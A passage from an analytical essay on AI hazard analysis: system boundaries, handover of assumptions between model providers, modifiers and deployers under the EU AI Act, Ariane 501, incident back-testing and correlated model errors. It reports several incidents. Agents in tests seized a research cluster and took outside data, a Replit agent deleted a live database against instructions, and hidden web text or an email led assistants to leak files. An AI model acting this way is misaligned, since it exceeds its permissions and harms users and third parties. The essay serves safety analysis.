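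Their argument is sound for effects that no single developer controls, such as a shift in the balance of power after several companies automate their research. It is less convincing for direct damage to outsiders. The paper concentrates on the loss of proprietary information and the loss of human control over the company's own infrastructure or code. An analyst who considered only these losses would record the agents' control of OpenAI's research cluster but not the private data they took from Hugging Face.

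STPA doesn't require that choice, because a loss may fall outside the system boundary, like the missed rent payment in the refund example. The analyst can keep the boundary at the organisation and add the loss "damage to other people's systems or data". This leads to requirements a developer can act on, such as cutting off outside access when a test goes wrong, keeping records that let a victim trace an intrusion, and naming the person who must warn them. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion into its systems four days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests.

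A boundary at the edge of the organisation can also be too narrow to cover all the work. An outside partner built the evaluations in which Claude reached the open internet, and an analyst who examined only the developer's own staff and servers would miss that partner's configuration. Under the control rule, the configuration belongs inside the boundary because the developer can write conditions into the contract and check the connection before each run.

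## Dividing the analysis between model provider, modifier and deployer

A developer can inspect one partner's network before each test, but a model provider with thousands of customers can't inspect everything they build. The firms therefore have to divide the hazard analysis so that every part of the system falls within at least one firm's boundary. For this to work, each firm must tell the next what it assumed, and the next must check whether those assumptions are true.

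Engineers call such a condition an assumption of use. The maker of a component assumes it holds, and whoever builds the component into a larger system has to verify it.

### Parts for an unknown vehicle

Car suppliers often develop a part before they know which vehicle it will go into. ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a part a safety element out of context. A radar sensor for emergency braking shows how the method works:

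1. The supplier imagines a vehicle. It might assume that the car travels at no more than 180 km/h, and that the car's computer will warn the driver and switch off emergency braking if the sensor reports a fault.
2. It derives safety requirements for the sensor from these assumptions, builds and tests the sensor against them, and documents both.
3. The carmaker analyses the hazards of the real vehicle and compares the results with the supplier's list.
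4. If they don't match, the carmaker changes the vehicle, asks the supplier to change the sensor, or buys a different one.

The supplier can't complete the hazard analysis alone, because the harm depends on what the vehicle does with the sensor's signal.

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant. A supplier that claims its component meets the standard must give customers a safety manual. The manual identifies the exact version, describes what the component does and how it can fail, and sets limits on its use. For a pressure sensor, it might give a temperature range and require a test every 12 months. If the plant tests the sensor only every three years, the supplier's reliability figures no longer apply.

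A supplier can only pass on the assumptions it has noticed, however, and it may overlook one that has always been true.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its maiden flight. The European Space Agency and the French space agency, CNES, set up an independent inquiry, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996). The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit's design, particularly its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

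One function in that software aligned the unit before launch and had no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, so that the launch team could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the engineers kept it so that both rockets would run the same software.

The function calculated a value related to horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value exceeded the limit. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit, which ran identical software, failed a fraction of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

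Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that might cause it. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep those three in range. This was true of horizontal speed on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5.

The project had at least three opportunities to discover the problem.

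| Stage | What the partners did | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the unit | They agreed on its requirements together | Ariane 5's flight path |
| Testing the unit | The supplier tested it rigorously for environmental conditions, beyond what Ariane 5 required | A test with Ariane 5's countdown and flight path |
| Testing the whole flight control system | Engineers simulated many complete flights | The real units, which they replaced with software models because they considered them already qualified |

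The Board found that the unit's specification did not state the operating limits imposed by its design. It wrote that declaring such limits "should be mandatory for every mission-critical device" and would have revealed the conflict with the new flight path. It also recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the software, and that outside reviewers examine the substance of an argument rather than confirm that someone has checked it.

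The supplier followed the specification it received, so it would be wrong to blame only the supplier. The partners decided together, at several contractual levels, which variables to protect, and their reasoning then became hard to find among the project's many documents. A carmaker's check in step 3 above would have failed in the same way, because the assumption about speed was not on any list.

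### A general-purpose model as a component

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies a similar division to a language model. In its example, a company called RobotCorp uses an agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write and submit software changes. The system boundary includes the model, RobotCorp's scaffold and the permissions RobotCorp grants. The base agent, as supplied, is part of the environment, along with the internet and RobotCorp's corporate functions. RobotCorp relies on the base agent, but its safety case covers only the configured version. The paper also requires a record of how the system may change during the period the safety claim covers.

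This makes RobotCorp's task manageable, but the analysis then covers a flaw in the base model only if the model's provider has looked for it and told RobotCorp. A provider would find that difficult, for the reasons given in the comparison with the radar sensor.

| What the method needs | Radar sensor | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| A full description of what the part does | Range, accuracy and response time | None, because the model can attempt almost any written task |
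| An imagined setting | One typical vehicle | Thousands of unlike products |
| Assumptions the integrator can check | Top speed, response to a fault signal | Some, such as the length of inputs, but not how the model will treat an unfamiliar request |
| A part that stays the same | A fixed version number | The provider may update a model that it hosts |

The lack of a full description is the hardest of these problems. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) points out that the standard expects engineers to specify a component's function completely, which they can't do for software that learns from inherently incomplete data. It recommends setting separate safety requirements for functions that nobody can specify, and using machine learning only in individual components. That advice predates general-purpose models, which often perform most of a product's functions and so are hard to confine to one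 component.

The supplier's list of assumptions applies better to general-purpose AI models than its guarantee does. A model provider can't promise that its model will summarise any document correctly, but it can disclose that it tested summaries only in English, on documents under 50 pages, and with a person checking the results.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) suggests using an assurance case, which is built like a safety case, to check whether such a list is complete. A reviewer can ask whether the manufacturer has considered everything relevant about the actual use, and whether the supplier has considered how the manufacturer will integrate the component. A firm that only follows a standard leaves the argument for completeness implicit, so a reviewer has less to challenge. If the Ariane partners had been required to argue that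 their list of conditions was complete, they might have noticed that the flight path was missing.

### What Article 53 requires from the model provider

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must give information to firms that intend to build the model into their AI systems. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the information must give these firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties. The article has applied since 2 August 2025.

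Annex XII sets the minimum content. It includes:

- the tasks the model is intended for and the types of AI system it can go into
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the release date, the means of distribution, the architecture and the number of parameters
- how the model interacts with other hardware and software, and what a firm needs to integrate it
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
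- the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider selected them.

Unlike a safety manual, Annex XII leaves out known failure modes and test results. The provider must record its evaluation results in a separate file, which the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models) and national authorities can request. A provider that hands over only the Annex XII items may still breach Article 53, because the firm receiving them can hardly have a good understanding of the model's limitations without knowing how it fails. But the provider initially decides what to include and may protect trade secrets.

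The duty also does not apply to open-source models unless they pose systemic risk. It benefits only firms that build AI systems, so a hospital that buys a finished product has no right to the information under this article.

### The one-third rule for modifiers

Suppose a software firm wants to sell hospitals a tool that drafts discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which medicines the patient now takes. The firm starts with a general-purpose model with 100 billion parameters, which its provider trained on 20 trillion tokens using 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The firm then trains the model further on a million old discharge summaries.

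Under the European Commission's one-third rule, the firm becomes the provider of a new model only if this training uses more than 4 × 10²⁴ operations. If each letter has 1,500 tokens and the firm goes through the letters three times, it trains on 4.5 billion tokens:

6 × 10¹¹ × 4.5 × 10⁹ = 2.7 × 10²¹ operations.

That is about 1,500 times below the threshold. To reach it, the firm would need roughly 1.5 billion letters.

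The criterion comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations if that model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. The software firm would be below both thresholds.

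A modifier that crosses the threshold has duties under Article 53 only for its own changes, so it doesn't have to describe the original model. But if the original model poses systemic risk, as the law presumes it does in this example, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on all the duties for such models, including assessing and reducing systemic risks.

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether the modification creates a hazard. If the old letters often omit test results that were still pending when the patient went home, the model may learn to omit them too. The original provider has never seen the letters, and Article 53 does not require the software firm to document what the model learned from them.

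The firm may still have duties as the provider of an AI system, but the most demanding ones apply only if the system is high-risk.

### Articles 25 to 27 for high-risk systems

Article 25 determines who counts as the provider of a high-risk system, and so who must carry out the hazard analysis. A distributor, deployer or other firm takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
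- substantially modifies such a system and it remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The earlier provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the new one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, details this cooperation by requiring the earlier provider, where relevant, to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. These items are much closer to a safety manual than Annex XII is.

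However, the earlier provider has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppose a general chat assistant's terms forbid high-risk uses, but a hospital uses it to decide which emergency patients to see first, which is a high-risk use. The hospital becomes the provider and has to analyse the system, but the assistant's maker doesn't have to disclose how it fails.

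Paragraph 4 of the same article might help the hospital. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model or component for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs. It contains no exception for suppliers that have forbidden high-risk uses, and its open-source exception does not cover general-purpose models. The hospital could argue that the assistant's maker counts as a third-party supplier under this paragraph. The maker would reply that this reading makes the opt-out in paragraph 2 almost useless. The text is unclear, though the maker's reading seems more natural when the maker never agreed to supply a high-risk system. A firm that openly buys a model for a high-risk product is in a much stronger position.

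Article 26 covers the deployer's part of the analysis. A deployer must follow the instructions for use, appoint competent people with the authority to oversee the system, and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider first.

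That report goes to the provider of the AI system, and Article 26 has no rule for passing it on to the model's provider. If 20 hospitals use products from 20 software firms, all built on the same model, each firm might see only one strange error, and the pattern might go unnoticed.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. It applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it may affect and how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. The deployer can reuse an assessment by the provider, but that assessment may include assumptions that are wrong for the deployer, such as how many doctors a hospital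 has on duty.

These articles probably do not apply to a tool that only drafts letters for a doctor to check and sign. If its maker intends it to recommend treatment, EU medical device law may apply and make it high-risk. Article 26 would then apply, but Article 27 would not, because it covers only high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The high-risk duties start no earlier than December 2027. Until then, the information that Article 53 requires is the only one of these handovers in force.

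### When one company makes both the model and the system

A company that builds both the model and the product does not have to hand anything over to another firm. Since the 2026 amendments, it also has a single supervisor for both, the AI Office. Under Article 75, the Office has exclusive responsibility for AI systems based on a general-purpose model if the same provider, or companies in the same group, developed both. It receives reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems of this kind and can investigate their providers.

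The exceptions include AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, critical infrastructure, and certain systems for the courts. National authorities would therefore remain responsible for a medical device, even if the model's developer made it. Systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide are also partly excluded.

Deployers outside the company also remain under national supervision. If the model's developer sold the letter-drafting tool directly to hospitals, the AI Office would supervise the developer and a national authority would supervise the hospital. If a model error then led to a wrong letter and a tired doctor failed to notice it, neither supervisor would be responsible for the whole sequence. The national authority could ask the AI Office to look into the developer's part, and the Office would have up to four months to say whether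 it will act.

### A handover sheet for discharge summaries

In this example, the tool reads the patient's record and drafts a summary, which a doctor corrects and signs. The software firm is both the downstream modifier and the provider of the AI system. The model provider, the software firm and the hospital can write down their assumptions whether or not the law requires it.

| Assumption | Who verifies it | How | If it fails |
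|---|---|---|---|
| The tool receives the complete, current record | Software firm and hospital IT staff | Compare the tool's input with the full record for 200 past stays | A medicine that doctors had stopped may reappear. The tool makes no drafts until the connection works |
| The record fits the model's maximum input | Software firm | Compare the longest stays with the provider's stated limit | The model may miss early notes. The tool declines, and a doctor writes the letter |
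| The model adds no medicine that is not in the record | Software firm, with hospital doctors | Two doctors check 300 drafts against the records | A patient may take the wrong medicine. The tool copies the list from the prescribing system instead |
| The model works for each ward's patients and languages | Hospital | Test each ward separately, including children's doses | The hospital excludes the ward |
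| Further training has not made the model less reliable | Software firm | Run the same tests before and after training | The firm goes back to the original model |
| Documents in the record contain no instructions that the model will follow | Software firm | Place a harmless instruction in a test referral letter | An outsider could change the summary. The firm isolates or filters outside documents |
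| The model version does not change without notice | Software firm, through its contract with the model provider | Record the version for each draft and repeat the tests before any change | Earlier results no longer apply. The hospital suspends the tool until the firm has repeated the tests |
| The doctor notices errors before signing | Hospital | Mix 20 drafts with known errors into 200 practice drafts | Errors reach the family doctor. The hospital gives doctors more time or withdraws the tool |

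The third and last assumptions depend on each other, though each sounds reasonable on its own. The software firm may accept occasional invented statements because a doctor checks every draft, while the hospital may allow little time for checking because the firm describes the tool as accurate.

Some illustrative figures show why the two parties need to exchange results. If the doctors find no invented medicine in 300 drafts, the true rate is probably below 1%. A hospital with 40,000 discharges a year could still get up to 400 drafts with an invented medicine. With 400 such drafts, 40 wrong letters would go out if doctors notice 90% of the errors, and 160 if they notice 60%.

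The test with 20 known errors does not show which figure is right. If doctors notice 18 of the 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%, which means between about 5 and 130 wrong letters a year. The planted errors may also be easier to notice than real ones, since a model tends to invent medicines that fit the patient's illness. The hospital should therefore ask the software firm for examples of the model's real mistakes and use those in the practice drafts.

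### What model documentation answers

Annex XII gives the software firm direct information on only one of the eight assumptions, the maximum input. The information on training data may help with the assumptions about languages and patient groups. For everything else, the firm has to test the model, negotiate a contract or ask the hospital.

There is little evidence on how well published documentation serves such firms. Ziosi and colleagues, citing earlier studies, report that developers have adopted model cards and system cards unevenly, and that most organisations do not systematically list ways people might misuse their systems. These findings show that documents are often missing or incomplete, but not whether firms can use the ones they have. A more useful study would give software firms the documentation for several models, ask them to complete a sheet like the one above, and count the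 assumptions they could settle without contacting the provider.

Even detailed test results may not apply to a hospital. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which describes the early version of AILuminate, warns that a good result for general chat does not automatically extend to more specific uses such as therapy or financial advice. A provider that publishes such a score should state this limit alongside it, and the software firm should not treat the score as evidence about discharge letters.

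### Who should carry the work

Critics complain that model providers push risk onto customers who can do little about it, and the complaint has a technical basis. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) warns that every model adapted from a general one inherits its defects. A hospital using an adapted model, for example, can't retrain the underlying model and may not even know which one its supplier uses. Leaving customers to search for defects also makes every hospital repeat the same work.

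Providers reply that only deployers know the setting in which a model is used. System safety researchers support this premise, and *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), for example, argues that a model can't be safe in isolation. The provider's tests can't show whether a doctor at the end of a night shift reads the medicine list.

But this reply only shows why the hospital must check its own wards. It does not justify the provider withholding what it knows about the model, such as how often its output contains invented facts when a record is incomplete. This makes the opt-out in Article 25 hard to defend. A provider may reasonably refuse to support a use it has forbidden, but customers will sometimes ignore the ban, and disclosing failure modes the provider already knows about would take little effort.

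Deployers and modifiers also have to pass information back to the model provider. A provider can't test for conditions that no customer has described, just as the supplier of Ariane's inertial unit could not test for a flight path that its specification left out. Hospitals should tell the software firm about unusual wards, long stays and actual errors, and the firm should tell the model provider about whatever concerns the model.

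Sometimes nobody can verify an assumption with reasonable effort. The provider may refuse to disclose its test results, or the hospital may have no doctors free to check 300 drafts. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* suggests that a simpler system may make more sense than a general-purpose one in many safety-critical settings. The hospital can use a simpler system for part of the letter by copying the medicines directly from its prescribing system and using the model to draft only the account of the stay.

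## Checking what a boundary leaves out

The handover sheet for the discharge letters listed eight assumptions, but the firms cannot tell from the sheet whether they missed any others. Anyone reviewing a finished hazard analysis has the same problem. To find omissions, the reviewer needs something the analysts did not use, such as a different boundary, a record of accidents or a second team.

### Ten hazards under five boundaries

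Take a general assistant for office work that can browse the web and run code. One company develops the model, and a software firm builds the assistant on it. An analysis could have any of these boundaries:

- **Weights alone:** testers send the model prompts without giving it any tools.
- **Model in foreseeable systems:** the developer tests the model with the tools and software it expects customers to add.
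- **Product by intended purpose:** the software firm studies the assistant and its users, for the uses its documents describe.
- **Developer's organisation:** the developer studies its own staff, procedures and internal use of the model.
- **Society:** a regulator, for example, studies many companies and products together.

In the table, "inside" means the analysts would look for the hazard, "assumed" means they would rely on a safeguard or condition without checking it, and "outside" means the hazard would not come up. The entries are the author's illustration, and another analyst could defend different ones.

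| Hazard | Weights | Foreseeable systems | Product | Organisation | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A member of the public gets a usable protocol for a dangerous pathogen | Inside | Inside | Assumed | Assumed | Inside |
| 2. The assistant presents an invented fact as something it found online | Assumed | Inside | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| 3. Hidden text on a web page makes the assistant run code that sends out a client's file | Outside | Inside | Inside | Outside | Outside |
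| 4. A user leaves out half the facts and follows the wrong advice | Outside | Assumed | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| 5. A manager ranks job applicants with the assistant, which its terms forbid | Outside | Inside | Assumed | Outside | Inside |
| 6. An unreleased version breaks into another company's computers during a test | Outside | Assumed | Outside | Inside | Assumed |
| 7. A warning reaches nobody with the authority to pause the model | Outside | Outside | Assumed | Inside | Assumed |
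| 8. The developer updates the model, and the software firm's test results no longer apply | Outside | Outside | Assumed | Inside | Outside |
| 9. Hundreds of products built on the model make the same mistake | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| 10. Two firms' assistants react to each other and drive a price far from its usual level | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Inside |

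The pathogen hazard is "assumed" for the product because the software firm can't inspect the weights and relies on the developer's safeguards. It is also "assumed" for the organisation because analysts would check who approves a release but take the test results as given.

Testers who examine only the weights can measure how often the model invents facts, but they may assume that web browsing will correct the errors. They would miss the hazard of hidden text on web pages, because such text has no effect until the model has tools.

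Participants in Bean and colleagues' medical study often left relevant facts out of their messages. The developer's test prompts usually contain all the relevant facts, so only the product analysis covers hazard 4. A developer that asks what customers will probably do includes the ranking of applicants inside its boundary. The software firm may rely on its ban. Hazards 6 to 8 have causes in the developer's procedures, while hazards 9 and 10 can occur only when there are several products.

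Together, the product, organisation and society boundaries contain all ten hazards, and no hazard is inside more than one of them. This result is partly artificial, because the list deliberately includes hazards that distinguish the boundaries. For the same reason, although only one hazard is marked "inside" for the weights, this does not mean that testing them is nearly useless.

A reviewer can make a similar table for a real analysis, and should list the hazards before reading the analysis. Each "assumed" entry needs a person who verifies the assumption and evidence that they did. An "outside" entry may be sensible if another organisation covers the hazard, so the reviewer should ask which one. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) includes a checklist for makers of safety tests to report much of this information, including the risks they excluded, the deployment conditions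 they assumed, and how their coverage compares with that of earlier tests.

### Back-testing against recorded incidents

A reviewer's own list has blind spots, so it helps to use events that nobody chose for the purpose. In a back-test, the reviewer collects real incidents with similar products and checks whether each one would have fallen inside the boundary as written.

Incident databases contain plenty of material. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. These figures are not directly comparable, because the two databases define incidents differently and the OECD monitor can split one event into several entries when news articles about it appear more than a few days apart.

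A back-test has four steps:

1. Choose incidents from after the analysts finished their work, so that they cannot have copied hazards from them.
2. For each incident, note who suffered the harm, which parts were involved and what conditions made it possible.
3. Mark the incident as inside, assumed or outside, using only what the analysts wrote about their boundary at the time.
4. Ask a second reviewer to mark a sample independently, and discuss the disagreements.

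The third step guards against hindsight. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. If the written boundary never mentioned access to live databases, this incident was outside it, even though an analyst may feel afterwards that "unreliable output" always covered it.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the Replit case with an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that an email could make Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything in it, but nobody documented harm to a customer. A back-test should separate such demonstrations from incidents that caused harm, though both can show that a boundary is too narrow.

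#### What companies told their investors

The largest published comparison of this kind uses company filings instead of hazard analyses. Companies listed in the United States have to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examines 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed an AI system involved in an incident. The researchers sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into the same 24 types, mostly with language models, and checked samples by hand. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare filings from before and after the event.

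In half of these cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as false information or security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to social systems, such as disinformation or the concentration of power.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, disclosed this type of risk in its filings both before and after the incident. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet disclosed no risk of that type in either filing.

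The companies disclosed only 1% of the social harms in advance, and chance does not explain why the figure was so low. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year, it rose to 29%.

These companies may not have broken any rule, since the filings exist to protect investors. The study shows what an organisation can leave out when it counts only its own losses. The data cannot show whether the companies' internal hazard analyses were equally narrow, and the sample did not include private developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

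The study also shows that the result of a back-test depends on how broad the risk categories are. Companies missed 50% of the incidents when risks were divided into 24 types, 42% with seven broader groups, and 26% when a warning about any AI harm counted as a match. A reviewer should therefore fix the level of detail before looking at the incidents, or a vague boundary will appear to cover more than it does.

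#### What the tests cover

Kumar and colleagues similarly compared a safety benchmark, InjecAgent, with their registry of 487 records of failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses involving AI agents. In 92 of the records there was no attacker, and 87 of those 92 caused real harm. In all 1,054 InjecAgent cases, an attacker hides instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. The cases cover only three of the registry's twelve categories for where an incident can arise, such as browser agents or coding agents. A developer that relied on InjecAgent alone would not have tested for anything like the Replit deletion.

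InjecAgent tests one kind of attack by design, so this criticism applies to relying on it alone, not to the benchmark itself. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, and they warn that nobody can tell from their records how often agents fail.

Other benchmarks probably have the same gap. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and found that their makers had not validated the results against incidents in real use. In 26 of the 40, the agents had only restricted tools, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent behaved safely or merely lacked the means to do damage.

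Developers' documents also have gaps. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares about 3,000 distinct risks extracted from nearly 460,000 model cards with researchers' lists and the AI Incident Database. Developers concentrated on technical problems such as bias, while researchers concentrated on wider social effects. Both paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common in the incident records. Similarly, Allmendinger and colleagues found that company filings missed 42% of the incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation.

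Studies of this kind can also overstate a gap if they treat missing public evidence as a missing safeguard. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) reports that 77.1% of the 480 incidents it examined showed no evidence of the post-sale monitoring that Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. A company may have monitored its product without saying so publicly, and a reviewer with access to its files could check.

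#### What a good result is worth

A back-test can show that a boundary is too narrow, but a good result does not show that it is wide enough. Incident databases mostly contain events that journalists noticed or someone chose to report. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, these may be the events that attracted the most attention, and past incidents may not resemble future ones.

The method also favours analyses of everyday failures. Nobody has yet caused an epidemic with the help of an AI model, so including that hazard in a boundary does not improve its back-test result. A customer-service firm's list of complaints would probably match more incidents than a company's safety framework for catastrophic risks. A reviewer should use the result to add hazards, but never to remove one because it has no precedent.

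### Two teams and capture-recapture

A second team might think of hazards that have not yet caused an incident. If the two teams work separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed.

The method, called capture-recapture, comes from biology. To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them, releases them and later catches a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates how much of the whole population the first batch contained.

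Suppose team A finds 40 hazards in the office assistant, team B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Team A therefore found 20 of B's 30 hazards, or two thirds. If A also found two thirds of all the hazards that exist, the total is:

40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60.

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so they probably missed about 10. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance makes an estimate from such short lists uncertain. The total could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to about 70, so the teams may have missed anywhere from none to about 20.

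#### The independence assumption

The calculation requires independence, meaning team B is just as likely to find a hazard that team A missed as one that team A found. This is rarely true, because some hazards are much easier to find than others. In the following case, the teams produce the same lists as before, although 75 hazards exist.

| | Exist | A finds | B finds | Both find | Neither finds |
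|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious hazards | 25 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 1 |
| Obscure hazards | 50 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 24 |
| Total | 75 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 25 |

Within each row, the teams' findings are independent, so Team B finds 80% of the obvious hazards and 20% of the obscure ones, whether or not Team A found them. But the obvious hazards make the lists overlap more, so the formula still gives 60 even though the teams have missed 25 hazards instead of 10. Of those 25, 24 are obscure.

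Similar training, a common checklist or conversations between the teams would also make the estimate too low. The estimate would be too high if the teams divided the work, for example with A looking mainly at security and B at bad advice. If they then found only 5 hazards in common, the estimate would rise to 240, mostly because of that division rather than the number of hazards the assistant poses.

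The reviewer also has to decide when two entries describe the same hazard. Team A might write "the assistant leaks a client's file" and team B "hidden text on a web page triggers a file transfer". The estimated total is 80 hazards under a strict rule that yields 15 matches, but 50 under a generous rule that yields 24. The two teams should therefore agree in advance on how specific an entry must be, without discussing any actual hazards.

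Language models can also make the two teams' lists less independent. If both teams generate hazards with a language model, as Hong and colleagues did for their hiking assistant, they could easily get similar lists. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes the same weakness in methods that estimate models' error rates from how often the models agree. Those methods typically assume independent errors, so they fail when models make the same mistakes.

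Comparing two incident databases is not a substitute for using the teams. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicates among 602 candidate records, but they explain that the duplicates cannot show how many events nobody found or disclosed. Their sources overlap and are not random samples, so famous incidents appear in all of them and obscure ones are missing from all of them.

Because most of these problems make the lists overlap too much, a reviewer should usually treat the estimate as a minimum. Even so, if two competent teams share only a few hazards without having divided the work, neither list is close to complete.

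#### A boundary that both teams share

Even independent teams will miss hazards that their instructions exclude. If both teams have to analyse the assistant for its intended purpose, neither will list hazards 6, 9 or 10 from the earlier table. If they returned identical lists of 40 hazards, the formula would give zero missed hazards, even though both lists lacked those three.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) applies this reasoning to red teaming. Developers choose a set of harms in advance, and human or automated attackers who work within that set will miss any harm left out of it. Gaikwad found that prompts in languages other than English revealed harms in a current open-weight model that English benchmarks had missed. Gaikwad recommends using evaluators whose circumstances differ from the developers'.

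For the office assistant, the reviewer could give each team only a description of the product and let the team draw its own boundary. The reviewer would then compare the two boundaries before counting any hazards. If one team has included the developer's tests and the other has not, that difference is a finding. The capture-recapture formula applies only to the part of the system that both teams examined.

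Carlucci and colleagues point out that methods such as STPA are meant to open analysts' judgements to inspection rather than to remove them. Some disagreement between two teams about the boundary is therefore normal and does not show that either team was careless. The reviewer needs each team's reasons to decide which boundary to adopt.

### Many products with the same mistake

Both teams may also miss a hazard that arises only across several products, because they are studying just one. One shop that wrongly rejects a customer's refund causes an inconvenience, but if every shop rejects the same customer for the same reason, that person has nowhere else to go.

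Using different models may not solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that models often make the same mistakes. They took hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
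|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers allowed for these similarities. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

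The comparison with random choice probably overstates how alike the models are. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two people who had never met would also agree more often than chance. A mistake in the answer key would have the same effect, because two good models would both give the right answer and both count as wrong. Whatever the reason for the agreement, a company that uses one model to check another still needs them to make different mistakes.

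#### Why a second model helps less than expected

Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for this. Suppose two models each accept a false claim with probability p, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The probability that both accept it is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent (ρ = 0), 1% of false claims get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, which the researchers measured on average for models from the same family, about 4.2% get past both. With 0.26, their average for models from different families, about 3.3% do. Choosing a checker from another family helps a little, but the pair still accepts more than three times as many false claims as independent models would.

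The benefit of pairing models from different families was even less clear in the experiments. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models with simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to judge whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of classifier, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims if they came from the same family and 8.9% if they did not. With another type, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Differences in accuracy between models mattered more than family. These were judgements on fixed claims, so the figures may not carry over to a model that reviews another agent's work.

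#### Twenty employers and one applicant

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer ranks the same applicants with a language model and interviews the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model from a set of 20, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If all the employers shared one model and one job description, 75% would get no interview, because every employer would pick the same quarter.

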